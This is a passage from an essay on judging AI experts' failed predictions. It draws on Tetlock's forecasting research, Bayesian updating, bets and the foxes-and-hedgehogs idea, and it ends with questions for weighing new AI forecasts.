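| Bender and Koller: three plus five | GPT-3's published results, two months before they presented the paper | Anyone could read the results, though few could run the model |
| Hofstadter: GPT-3 and nonsense | A forum user's new prompt, within days | Yes, on the same model |
| Chomsky and co-authors: John, and the apple | ChatGPT's own answers at the time | Yes |
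| Caplan: exams | GPT-4, two months later | Yes |
| Kambhampati and LeCun: planning | o1, six or seven months later | Yes |
| LeCun: the pushed table | GPT-4, fourteen months later | Not on the public evidence |

Nobody needed inside knowledge from a laboratory to assess the claims in the first three rows. Caplan's bet is the clearest case where it would have helped, since OpenAI's staff were presumably already using GPT-4. It might also have warned Kambhampati about reasoning models. But he and Caplan were making claims about future systems, and an outsider could have allowed for better ones without seeing them.

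LeCun at Meta and Hinton at Google did have laboratory posts. Of their five settled claims, none was right on a strict reading and three were right on a charitable one. The academics without such posts, leaving out Marcus, have six settled claims, also with none right on a strict reading and three on a charitable one. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but there is no sign that a post helped. A post at one company also doesn't give access to a rival's models, and Hinton's mistake was largely about hospitals, where his access at Google didn't help him.

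Evidence from political forecasting supports the same conclusion. In Tetlock's study, access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite a comparison in which superforecasters, who were amateurs, beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions.

### What a concession should earn

A failed prediction should count less against an author who has since changed method. Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far new evidence should move a probability. When Tetlock's experts got a forecast wrong, the foxes changed their beliefs by 59% as much as the theorem required and the hedgehogs by 19%. When they got one right, the figures were 60% for the foxes and 80% for the hedgehogs.

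Suppose three people are each 90% sure of a theory, and then see three surprises, each four times as likely if the theory is false. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem ends up 12% sure. Someone who moves only 59% of the way to the theorem's answer after each surprise ends up 40% sure, and someone who moves 19% of the way is still 76% sure. All three saw the same evidence, so a count of misses wouldn't distinguish them, but it is a warning sign when someone sounds as certain after several misses as before.

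When the record is short, revision may even be the more useful sign. Himmelstein and colleagues found that, with fewer than 40 settled questions, the best single predictor of later accuracy was how many forecasts a person had made, partly because people who forecast the same question repeatedly were updating their views. That result comes from keen volunteers answering geopolitical questions, and their keenness may explain some of it. Still, it suggests that Hofstadter deserves real credit for changing his mind, Caplan for grading GPT-4 honestly, and Kambhampati for publishing o1's scores. That credit is a reason to trust their next forecasts more, though their old ones were still wrong.

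When experts admit that a prediction failed, listeners should also look at what they predict next. Luu recounts the case of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Ehrlich later admitted he would have lost the bet, but said in 2015 that his language about overpopulation "would be even more apocalyptic today". Hinton's latest predictions leave open whether the number of radiologists will rise or fall, which is an improvement.

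LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used after a miss: the test was flawed, a shock intervened, it was a close call, the timing was off, nobody can predict the future, it was the right mistake to make, or they had bad luck. Some of these are occasionally true, and Hinton's appeal to timing is partly true. A useful check is whether the speaker would accept the same defence from an opponent. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often claimed near misses for themselves, while almost nobody made the same allowance for other people whose predicted event had not happened.

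### Credit for naming a test or staking money

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that famous pundits have good reason to avoid forecasting contests. Even a pundit who does fairly well is likely to lose standing, since hardly anyone can match what their fans imagine. The sensible course for the pundit is to keep sounding bold while avoiding predictions specific enough to be checked.

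If listeners penalize only the claims that fail, they reward claims that can't be tested. LeCun's reputation suffered when he gave an example specific enough to be wrong, while his remarks about cats, which nobody could score, did him no harm. It would be fairer to treat a claim that nobody can score as no evidence of skill, even if the person who made it has never been proved wrong. When someone names a test in advance, the claim deserves a closer hearing, even from people who expect it to fail, because they will learn something either way.

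Betting money on a forecast adds evidence that the speaker believes it, but does not make the forecast more likely to be true. The odds may also reveal little about what each side believes. A bet is most informative when the speaker would lose a noticeable amount and both sides accept the judges.

### When the record should count for less, and when for more

Some criticism of AI doesn't depend on any forecast. The Prospect essay lists harms already under way, including low-quality generated content, the use of other people's work without permission, and the power of a few companies. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, saying that rules built around "a future fantasy" neglect the technology we already have. Bender could be right about data centres or copyright even if she were wrong about every arithmetic problem. In the same essay, she complains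 that journalists take industry insiders at their word and label critics as sceptics, which is partly justified given how Musk's and Amodei's forecasts with specific dates turned out.

Other arguments about harm depend on what the models can do. A critic who thinks that chatbots merely imitate competence will worry more about bad medical advice than about chatbots helping a skilled attacker. If the models turn out to be competent, that ranking of dangers needs to change. So the record should count against an argument to the extent that it relies on the failed claim.

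Critics with one big theory, or hedgehogs, are also useful to consult, even if they are often wrong. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, suggests talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then taking the average and the spread. None of his clients used this rule, but he thinks it roughly describes how they gathered information. Suppose the foxes put the chance of some advance at 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%, and the hedgehogs at 5% and 90%. Adding the hedgehogs moves the average only from 37.5% to about 41%, but it raises the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from about 6 points to 28. The client learns how wide the disagreement is and where to make contingency plans. The client has to hear from both hedgehogs, because listening only to Marcus, or only to Musk, gives a lopsided picture.

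The argument for giving the record more weight is that officials may rely on experts' predictions when deciding what to prepare for. LeCompte notes in a review that people lean most on designated experts when the stakes are highest, and a confident statement that something is impossible can end discussion of preparing for it. Suppose preparing for some AI capability costs $1 million and being caught unprepared costs $50 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the capability arriving exceeds 2%. An official who takes an expert's "never" to mean a 1% chance will not prepare, but one who takes it to mean 10% will.

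A handful of failed "never" claims about text, most of which failed within months, is enough to make 99% confidence in the next one unreasonable, even after allowing for people's tendency to quote failures. The record is too short to show that LeCun or Chomsky is usually wrong.

Officials should not conclude from this that every enthusiast is right. Hinton's advice about radiologists, for example, would have made a shortage worse. Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but he separates that prediction from the claim that AI will transform the world, and he is puzzled by how little growth or job loss there has been.

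A listener who hears a new prediction about AI, from a sceptic or an enthusiast, could ask:

1. What kind of claim is this, and how have other people's claims of that kind turned out?
2. How many of the speaker's claims have settled, and who chose the ones I have heard about?
3. Will the speaker give a number? If the answer is "never", would they accept a bet at 99 to 1?
4. What result, on which systems and by what date, would make them say they were wrong?
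5. What have they changed in their reasoning since their last miss?
6. Would they accept their own excuse from an opponent?
7. Would the policy they recommend still make sense if the prediction failed?
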